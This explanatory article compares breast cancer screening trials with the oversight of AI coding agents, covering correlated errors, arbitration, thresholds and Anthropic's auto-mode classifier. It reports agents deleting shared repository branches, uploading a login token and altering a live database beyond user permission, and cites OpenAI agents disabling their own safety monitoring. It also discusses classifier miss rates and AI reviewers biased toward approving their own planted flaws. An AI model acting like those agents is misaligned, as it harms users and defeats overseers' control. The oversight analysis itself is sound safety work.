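To see how the same AI can produce such different results, suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. A person flags 75% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women, while an AI flags 80% and 6%.

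If the two readers' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a cancer is 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%, so a programme that accepts a flag from either reader catches 95% of cancers. The chance that both clear a healthy woman is 0.96 × 0.94 = 90.2%, so this programme flags 9.8% of healthy women. A programme that acts only when both readers flag a woman catches 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of cancers and flags 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of healthy women.

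The AI and the human reader are unlikely to make independent errors, because a tumour that is hard for a person to see is often hard for an AI too. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same four of the 80 cancers. Suppose instead that they both miss the same 12.

| | Cancers flagged, independent mistakes | Cancers flagged, 12 missed by both | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
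| Person alone | 60 | 60 | 397 |
| AI alone | 64 | 64 | 595 |
| Either flags | 76 | 68 | 968 |
| Both must flag | 48 | 56 | 24 |

The person and the AI are each as accurate as before, but the AI now adds eight cancers to the person's 60 instead of 16. When the two find more of the same cancers, a programme that acts on either flag finds fewer cancers in total, while one that requires both flags finds more. Testing the AI alone cannot measure this overlap.

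In practice, AI and human readers miss many of the same cancers. In the NHS data of Kelly and colleagues, the AI flagged 54% of cancers and the first reader 44%. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 12.8 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual figure was 10.2, so the AI added only about half as many cancers to the first reader's total as independence would predict. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because many of the cancers that appeared later were not visible on the earlier mammogram.

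Paired studies tend to undercount the cancers that a radiologist and the AI would both miss. In the German study, the average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 known cancers and the AI missed 13. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that the two together would miss four or five, close to the three or so expected if their mistakes were independent. But the 115 include only cancers that at least one of the three readers had found, so any that all three missed are not counted.

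The false alarms of AI and human readers overlap too. When an AI clears some mammograms before people read the rest, a woman is recalled only if the AI passes her on and a person then flags her. This is the "both must flag" rule with a very low AI threshold. If false alarms were independent, clearing half of the mammograms would remove about half of the false alarms. In one simulation that Sossavi and colleagues included, the AI cleared 49% of examinations and recalls fell by only 22%. In another, it cleared 63% and recalls fell by 19%. The AI apparently also flags most of the women whom people recall needlessly.

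### What an arbitrator keeps

Most programmes recall women whom both readers flag and send disagreements to arbitration. In the example with 12 shared misses, arbitrators would see 12 cancers and 944 healthy women.

This example assumes that the arbitrators keep three quarters of the true flags and a fifth of the false ones. The comparison is with two people who are each as accurate as the person above and who miss 14 of the same cancers, since people's misses probably overlap more with each other's than with an AI's. The last column assumes that the arbitrators are more sceptical of flags that only the AI raised, and keep half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones.

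| | Two people | Person + AI, equal treatment | Person + AI, sceptical arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sent to arbitration | 774 | 956 | 956 |
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Cancers found after arbitration | 63 | 65 | 63 |
| False positives | 168 | 213 | 156 |
| Women recalled | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The AI is identical in the last two columns, so whether recalls rise or fall depends on arbitration. Sceptical arbitrators remove the whole gain in detection and leave recalls slightly lower than with two human readers. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is close to the London results, where a 17% gain in detection before arbitration shrank to under 3% and recalls fell slightly.

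Arbitration also narrowed the differences between centres in London. Warren and colleagues found that, with AI as second reader, the readers cleared 89.9% of healthy women at one centre and 86.5% at the other before arbitration, and 97.0% and 96.6% after it. But introducing AI lowered recalls only at the centre that arbitrates just disagreements, because the two centres had different recall rates beforehand.

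### One reader or two to begin with

In this example, the results also depend on what the AI is compared with. Compared with two people, a person and an AI treated as equal readers halve the initial human readings, find 3% more cancers and recall 20% more women. Compared with one person reading alone, the same pair saves no human readings, finds 8% more cancers and recalls 39% fewer women. Most of that drop in recalls comes from adding arbitration, since a lone reader's flags all lead to recall. A country that uses single reading could get much of the same reduction without AI by having a second person check every proposed recall.

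In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about real trials. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it. Ciurescu and colleagues warn against comparing this with the 29% increase in MASAI, because the AI had a different job there and the comparison group had two readers instead of one.

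### When the threshold moves

Changing the threshold can affect results as much as changing the workflow. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that an upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the AI's recall rate at the hospital service that later ran GEMINI. In the worked example, tripling the AI's false flags from 6% to 18% of healthy women would raise arbitrations from 956 to about 2,050. If arbitrators still upheld a fifth of the false flags, false positives would rise from 213 to about 480. The AI might catch a few more cancers, but staff would probably notice the longer arbitration queue first.

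De Vries and colleagues found that the AI would have flagged 91% of the cancers found at screening and 34% of the interval cancers when each software version had its own threshold. The hospital therefore froze changes to its machines for GEMINI, which an ordinary programme could not do for long. Even so, the AI flagged 14.6% of women at the live threshold, compared with 13.0% in older images from the same site. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating before the start, but the team had no time.

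A stricter threshold often reduces the workload while missing few additional cancers. In Aberdeen, moving the extra read from threshold 2 to threshold 1 would have cut reviews from 1,345 to 896 and missed one of the 11 cancers, though with so few cancers the true proportion missed could be much higher. In an Australian simulation that Sossavi and colleagues included, replacing one reader with AI raised arbitrations by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one.

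### The breast studies side by side

The table compares results with and without AI. The last column counts initial human readings unless otherwise noted. Kelly and colleagues' simulation is missing because it stopped before arbitration.

| Study | Placement | Design | Cancers per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm | Second reader | Paired, live | 4.5 → 4.7 | 2.9% → 2.8% | −50% |
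| Warren and colleagues, London | Second reader | Stored images, new arbitration | 7.6 → 7.8 | 4.2% → 3.9% | −50% |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Extra reader | Paired, live | 6.8 → 7.5 | 4.5% → 5.5% | None |
| GEMINI, Aberdeen | Extra reader | Paired, live | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 5.0% | None |
| GEMINI, main workflow | Second reader on agreed normals, plus extra reader | Part live, part simulated | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 4.4% | −19% to −31%, including arbitration |
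| MASAI, Sweden | Triage to one or two readers, with marks | Randomised | 5.0 → 6.4 | 2.0% → 2.2% (first 80,000 women) | −44% |
| AITIC, Córdoba | Clearing without a human; marks on the rest | Paired, live | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% | −64% |
| PRAIM, Germany | Normal tags and alerts for two readers | Observational, adjusted | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | None |
| Copenhagen | Triage to one or two readers, with marks | Before and after | 7.0 → 8.2 | 3.1% → 2.5% | −34% |
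| Córdoba, before AITIC | Marks for two readers | Before and after | 5.8 → 9.0 | 5.4% → 6.1% | None |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Marks for one reader | Paired, live | 5.0 → 5.7 | No significant change | None |
| American clinics | Marks for one reader | Before and after | 5.9 → 7.3 | 11.8% → 11.7% | None |

MASAI, AITIC, Copenhagen and the German study by Lehnen and colleagues all used Transpara. Lehnen and colleagues report that, according to the manufacturer, their version has the same algorithm as MASAI's. Yet across the four, the increase in detection ranged from 10% to 29%, and the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 22% rise. Recalls probably fell in Copenhagen partly because the rate had been unusually high beforehand. The rules in AITIC and the German study gave each a reason for more recalls. AITIC took place in Córdoba, which has no arbitration, and the German study gave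 the AI its own vote in addition to those of two people.

Transpara's scores were also distributed differently across studies. The software is designed to place about a tenth of women in each of its ten categories, but only about 7% of women in MASAI and 8% in the German study scored 10. In AITIC, 36% scored 8 to 10, rather than the expected 30%. Two programmes that apply the same rule to the same software can therefore double-read quite different shares of women.

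Relative gains also depend on how many cancers the programme was already finding. GEMINI, AITIC and PRAIM each found one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but this was a gain of 10% for GEMINI in Aberdeen, 15% for AITIC in Córdoba and 18% for PRAIM in Germany. Aberdeen started from a higher rate, partly because Britain leaves three years between screens.

The largest gain in the table, 54% in Córdoba before AITIC, comes from one of the weakest designs. That study is one of the two behind the 1.31 ratio for marks in the meta-analysis, whose text wrongly calls both American. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised programmes, including PRAIM and Copenhagen, and found a 22% gain. They distrust this result because confounding would also produce gains this large and consistent.

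Ciurescu and colleagues also compared recall rates with and without AI in six programmes. The ratio ranged from 0.79 in an American clinic to 1.13 in Córdoba. They conclude that whether AI raises or lowers recalls depends on the threshold and on how the programme settles disagreements, not on the algorithm. GEMINI supports this conclusion more directly than the six programmes do, because recalls in Aberdeen rose under some ways of using the AI and fell under others, with the same algorithm and the same women.

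The algorithm still matters for detection. Across 14 studies of AI reading alone, Ciurescu and colleagues found an average area under the curve of 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. The four European studies averaged 0.93, and six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.84. Three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data, so the gap could come from the location or the AI system. Accuracy was no better in more recently published studies.

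Finally, programmes differ in the share of examinations the AI can read. Mia excluded about one in ten in Aberdeen, slightly more than the Google system did in London. The Aberdeen researchers left the women whose examinations were excluded out of their comparisons, so a 10.4% rise in detection among the remaining women would be a little over 9% across everyone who attended.

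## How the work of AI agents is reviewed today

Developers of AI agents now use AI reviewers in several of the roles that screening programmes have tried, and a few have published figures on how well this works.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. A user gives it a task, and it reads files, runs commands and edits code, choosing each step based on the result of the last, until it finishes or asks a question. Nearly half of the actions in the sample of customers' agents used for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) were for software engineering, so most of the published evidence is about code.

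People check agents' finished work because it often isn't good enough. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). People also check individual actions, because some do immediate damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. Each time, the agent was working on the user's task but went beyond what the user had allowed.

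Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, which is close to the share of women screened for breast cancer in England who have it. Many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are presumably harmless, so a person who checks every action probably sees even more normal cases for each problem than a radiologist does.

### What happens when users approve every action

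Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone is little evidence of how well users reviewed them, since an English breast screening reader clears about 95% of mammograms and may be doing the job well. It matters more whether the few requests that users refuse include the dangerous ones.

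Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. The table is calculated from the published counts.

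| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped only 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands, much as radiologists and AI miss many of the same cancers.

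The 13.6% probably understates how well developers protect their own systems, because the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Laboratory reading studies have the same weakness. The testers' performance also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The Norwegian radiologists described earlier declined far less over a long batch of mammograms. Some of the testers' decline may reflect differences between them, since people who click through quickly reach 50 requests sooner.

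Users seem to take larger decisions more seriously. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, though a rejection may only mean the user preferred another approach.

Many users had stopped checking commands at all. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, a classifier adds a check where there was none, just as AI eye screening in American clinics often examines patients who would otherwise not be examined.

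### A classifier as the filter

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, under the name "auto mode". Anthropic's earlier engineering account explains how it works:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
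2. For other actions, the classifier gives a quick one-word verdict, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
3. If that verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same action again and reasons step by step. The second verdict stands.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

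Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions allowed | Synthetic leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check works like arbitration. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions the first check caught. The London arbitrators dismissed a quarter of the cancers that reached them. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

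In most of the misses Anthropic studied, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Radiologists make a similar error when they examine a cancer and judge it harmless.

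If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier's error rates would produce about five false blocks for each dangerous action stopped, which is close to the ratio of false to true recalls in English breast screening. But a false block does much less harm than a false recall, because the agent usually just tries another way, whereas a recalled woman has more tests and perhaps a biopsy.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic hid the explanations so that the agent could not use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hid the output because it may contain hostile instructions. When the engineers included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When they hid the user's messages as well as the explanations and output, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked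 things that users had clearly asked for.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context about the systems it protects. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo designed these attacks to find weak points, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, as radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study chose their own viewer, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

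Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval in borderline cases.

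### How users change with experience

Claude Code users loosened their control over time, according to Anthropic's data from before the new default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

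Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a turn without approval requests may simply run longer and give the user more time to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

Most interruptions probably have little to do with safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The interruption rate is a bit like a recall rate reported without the interval cancer rate, because it measures how often people act but not what they miss.

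People also check harder work less closely. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Claude partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. This is a little like the Hong Kong eye-scan AI passing uncertain scans to an ophthalmologist, but nobody has checked whether Claude stops at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

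### AI as a critic of code

AI can also act as a second reader of finished code. In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off, in which a critic that reports more of the real bugs also tends to report more that don't exist. Setting up such a critic therefore involves choosing a threshold, as in a screening programme, and a developer who has to dismiss many imaginary bugs is in much the same position as the London arbitrators.

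### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a form of triage in which an AI decides the cases it is sure about and people decide the rest. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority.

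The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold because it did best on these same ones.

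They then tried nine ways of helping people with those harder sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence helped when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong, an effect much like radiologists' automation bias. The only version that raised accuracy overall showed the search results and the passages the AI had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. With this version, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and stayed about the same where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

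With this help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the last two percentage points of improvement probably came from practice, because many of the raters had done the task before. When people from the same pool later rated without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output made people's ratings worse.

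The AI judged 1,638 sentences that no person saw and got about 125 of them wrong, which was roughly three quarters of the errors left in the best version. It was confident in these wrong answers, so a rule based on confidence cannot find them.

A follow-up suggests that the method does not transfer easily. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. With one set excluded because it was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model) was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between the AI and people by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

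People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could not have raised accuracy by more than 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was also about the same whether it was right or wrong. Even on the questions it was least sure about, it was right more often than people without help (37.7% against 28.4%), so handing those questions to people would have made the results worse.

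The people in both studies were recruited online and were not specialists, so experienced engineers reviewing code might add more. But the result on deception is discouraging. One test set, SHADE-Arena, contains records of agents at work, with some of the agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The AI judged 58% of the 64 test cases correctly, while the majority vote of people was correct on 42%. Splitting each question into smaller parts helped on other subjects but not on deception.

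### When nobody can check the answer

Some agents now do research, and someone has to judge whether their proposals are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can make this judgement for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was clearly better than the other.

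The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing would produce. Those two were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

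Part of the problem is that the models are easily swayed by how the proposals are presented. Changing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing.

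*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which of these proposals would have led to useful research. In breast screening, by contrast, a missed cancer is usually found eventually. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. The 77% applies only to the comparisons left after the filter had removed the harder ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

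AI does much better when it can test its ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In TASTE, a model chooses between two proposals and gets no results to learn from.

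## What the screening trials imply for overseeing AI agents

Screening and the review of agents' work both look for rare problems, but screening researchers benefit from four conditions that may not hold for agents. Missed disease shows up later, the mix of cases changes slowly, each visit needs one decision, and the disease does not react to being looked for.

### How far the comparison holds

Missed faults in code often come to light, and much sooner than missed cancers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs back to the code changes that had introduced them, then had AI agents review 1,000 of those changes. Within its top five comments, the best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before developers merged the change into the shared code, and 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only afterwards. These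 later bugs correspond to interval cancers, and a test that left them out would overstate how much the agent catches.

Researchers can also count how often developers undo a change. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), developers reverted 10.5% of Claude Code's changes within 90 days and 11.5% of people's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) discusses choices that affect such figures, including how long to follow the code and whether to compare changes across projects or only within one. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms, but outside code, people may never find out about the harm an agent does, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

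The mix of cases is far less stable for agents than in screening. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of bugs that Claude models caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. The agents that write the code are also changing, and presumably their mistakes are too. Performance also varied by codebase, falling by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to understand the wider project. A trial on EDITH's five-year timetable would report on agents that were no longer in use.

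Agents also make long sequences of decisions that depend on one another. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the history of real projects. The agents completed 95% of requests set one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code was about twice as likely to fail, and agents seldom repaired the earlier mistake. If readers miss a woman's cancer, she gets a fresh examination at her next screen, but an agent's mistake carries over into its next task. This favours checking during the work over a single check at the end, a choice that did not arise in the screening trials.

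Tumours do not react to being screened, but OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Screening trials do not show how well a review process works when agents undermine it, so an error rate measured on cooperative agents is a best case. The comparison with screening is most useful for ordinary mistakes in code and least useful for rare, deliberate harm outside code.

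### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An AI filter catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Cleared | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of the flagged actions, 4% are harmful, so a reviewer who approved all of them would be right 96% of the time. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of the harmful ones, as the London arbitrators did with cancers, the filter and reviewers together stop about seven of the ten harmful actions. The filter misses one of the other three, and the reviewers dismiss two.

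### Check a sample of what the filter clears

The one harmful action that the filter clears each day is very hard to find. Staff who audit a random 1% of cleared actions check 98 a day, so on average they would come across one harmful action every 100 days, after about 9,800 checks. They would still have to recognise it, and in Anthropic's coding study, testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

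A random audit is also slow to show that a filter has got worse. Suppose an update cuts the catch rate from 90% to 70%, so that three harmful actions a day get through instead of one. Over 300 days, 900 harmful actions would get through and the audit would find about nine of them, compared with about three before the update. If the team raised an alarm at seven or more finds, it would notice the drop about 80% of the time, and would get a false alarm about 3% of the time if the filter had not got worse.

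Tracking delayed outcomes, the counterpart of interval cancers, would show the difference between the filters much faster than auditing. Suppose one in ten of the missed actions comes to light within weeks, through a complaint, a breakdown or a later repair. Thirty days of reports would include about three cases with the old filter and nine with the new one, which is as informative as 300 days of auditing.

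Learning from later outcomes works only if the organisation logs actions and traces each problem back to one of them. Software projects already record who changed which line and when. When Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs they had collected, 37 were real faults that a reviewer could have caught. Later outcomes matter more when nobody reviewed the action beforehand. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed code changes had no record of human review.

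The precedents for auditing come from routine practice, not trials. Cytologists in the Chinese cervical programme read a random sample of the slides the AI had cleared, and English eye graders recheck 10% of normal photographs. The main objection is the amount of checking needed to find each harmful action. Rechecking the flags that reviewers dismissed takes less work per find. If reviewers in the example dismiss nearly all the harmless flags, about one dismissed flag in 90 is harmful, a rate about 100 times that among the cleared actions. In Aberdeen, senior readers who rechecked women flagged by the AI but cleared by people found one cancer for every 122 rechecked.

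Teams still need the random sample to catch mistakes that the filter makes with confidence. They can also plant known faults to measure the catch rate directly, but these should be rare, because reviewers flag more when they expect faults. The radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues seemed to do this with cancers.

### Let reviewers judge before they see each other's verdict

Cooper and colleagues found that English second readers were more likely to agree with the first reader's decision to recall a patient when they could see it. They also cite a Dutch programme without arbitration in which sensitivity was 83% when the second reader was blinded and 76% otherwise. Blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The evidence is moderately strong, but the English comparison is observational and showed no clear difference in the number of cancers detected.

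Two findings give reason for doubt. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed a wrong AI grade almost as often when they had formed their own opinion first as when they had not. In the French study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had read first. Both findings are compatible with a procedure in which the reviewer records a verdict, then learns what the other reviewer decided and who it was. A second review of a large code change from scratch may take more effort than it is worth, so this procedure suits high-stakes actions best.

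An AI reviewer needs a different kind of separation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output in the conversation. In one test, this made a reviewer five times as likely to approve code to which the model had added a security risk because of planted instructions. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

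Reviewing in a fresh conversation may be only a modest remedy. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that a fresh session raised the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, by only 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Khullar and colleagues found the bias strongest for actions the model had just produced, so developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples will tend to overestimate how well it performs.

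### Set thresholds on local data and reset them

The evidence for this rule is strong because the same problem appeared at several sites. In London, the Google system flagged two to three times as many women as the first reader until staff reset the threshold. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI pathway was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than two human readers on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the training images. That comparison is based on 35 cancers, so it is only a warning sign.

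Sites also adjust thresholds to match staff capacity. The service in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* used AI as an extra reader and tightened the threshold after two pilots so that radiologists could keep up. The share of women flagged for extra review fell from 11.2% to 7.4%. Over all three phases, the extra reviews found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls.

Resetting a threshold by the flag rate alone is risky. If the number of harmful actions in the example doubled, daily flags would rise only from 209 to 218, and nobody would notice. A team that resets the threshold to hold flags steady controls its workload but may lower the catch rate without knowing. The London team could compare the AI with a person who had read the same mammograms, but few organisations have someone judging every agent action. The number of flags that reviewers confirm as harmful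 is a better signal, because it would double along with the harmful actions.

### Show the arbitrator the evidence behind a flag

This rule has the weakest support of the six. Warren and colleagues recommended giving London's arbitrators more information than unlabelled boxes but did not test the idea, and Stockholm's radiologists dismissed most cases that only the AI had flagged, even though they could see the score.

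The best direct evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments. People judged more accurately when they saw the passages the AI had found, but its verdict and reasoning misled them when the AI was wrong. This suggests showing an agent's reviewer the command, what it would change and what the user asked for, as well as any risk score.

Evidence can also mislead people. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Their own review agents sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of the code. The evidence should therefore come from records of what the agent did, not from its explanation. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanation from its classifier for the same reason.

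### Measure the whole pipeline as well as the AI

This rule has the best support. In London, replacing the second reader with AI added 70 flagged cancers before arbitration but nine after it. In Córdoba, recalls rose in the live trial, although a simulation based on the standard readers' opinions would have shown a fall. A benchmark score for an AI reviewer corresponds to the figure before arbitration. The measure that matters is how many harmful actions take effect after people have dismissed some flags and the agent has tried other ways of doing the task.

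Whole-pipeline tests are slow and expensive, and on their own they do not show which part failed. MASAI changed three things at once, and its researchers are still separating the effects. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers got round this by using the recorded verdicts to compare several arrangements afterwards. An organisation that logs each reviewer's verdict separately can do the same, at least until it changes what the reviewers see.

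### Expect some of the saved reading to return as disputes

In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, AI cut initial human readings by 46.4% but raised arbitrations by 60.3%, so total reading time fell by only 32.1%. The Stockholm and London arbitration results are consistent with this. MASAI is the exception because its AI had no vote and could not trigger arbitration.

Overseeing agents may run into the same problem, because routine approval may involve very little checking. In the example, people look at 209 actions instead of 10,000, so the work falls by 90% even if each flag takes five times as long as a routine approval. But if a user spends five seconds approving a request and five minutes investigating a flag properly, approving everything takes about 14 hours and investigating the flags takes about 17. The filter would not save time in that case, but it would still be worth having because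 it catches far more.

An automatic block that makes the agent look for another approach avoids many of these disputes, unlike comments on finished code. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 proposed changes at one company, where developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each change.

### When the reviewer and the agent share a model family

All of this assumes that a reviewer catches some of what the agent or the first reviewer got wrong. Two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both miss a fault:

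both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal states. The average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. The table applies these correlations to a filter that misses 10% of harmful actions and a second AI reviewer.

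| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

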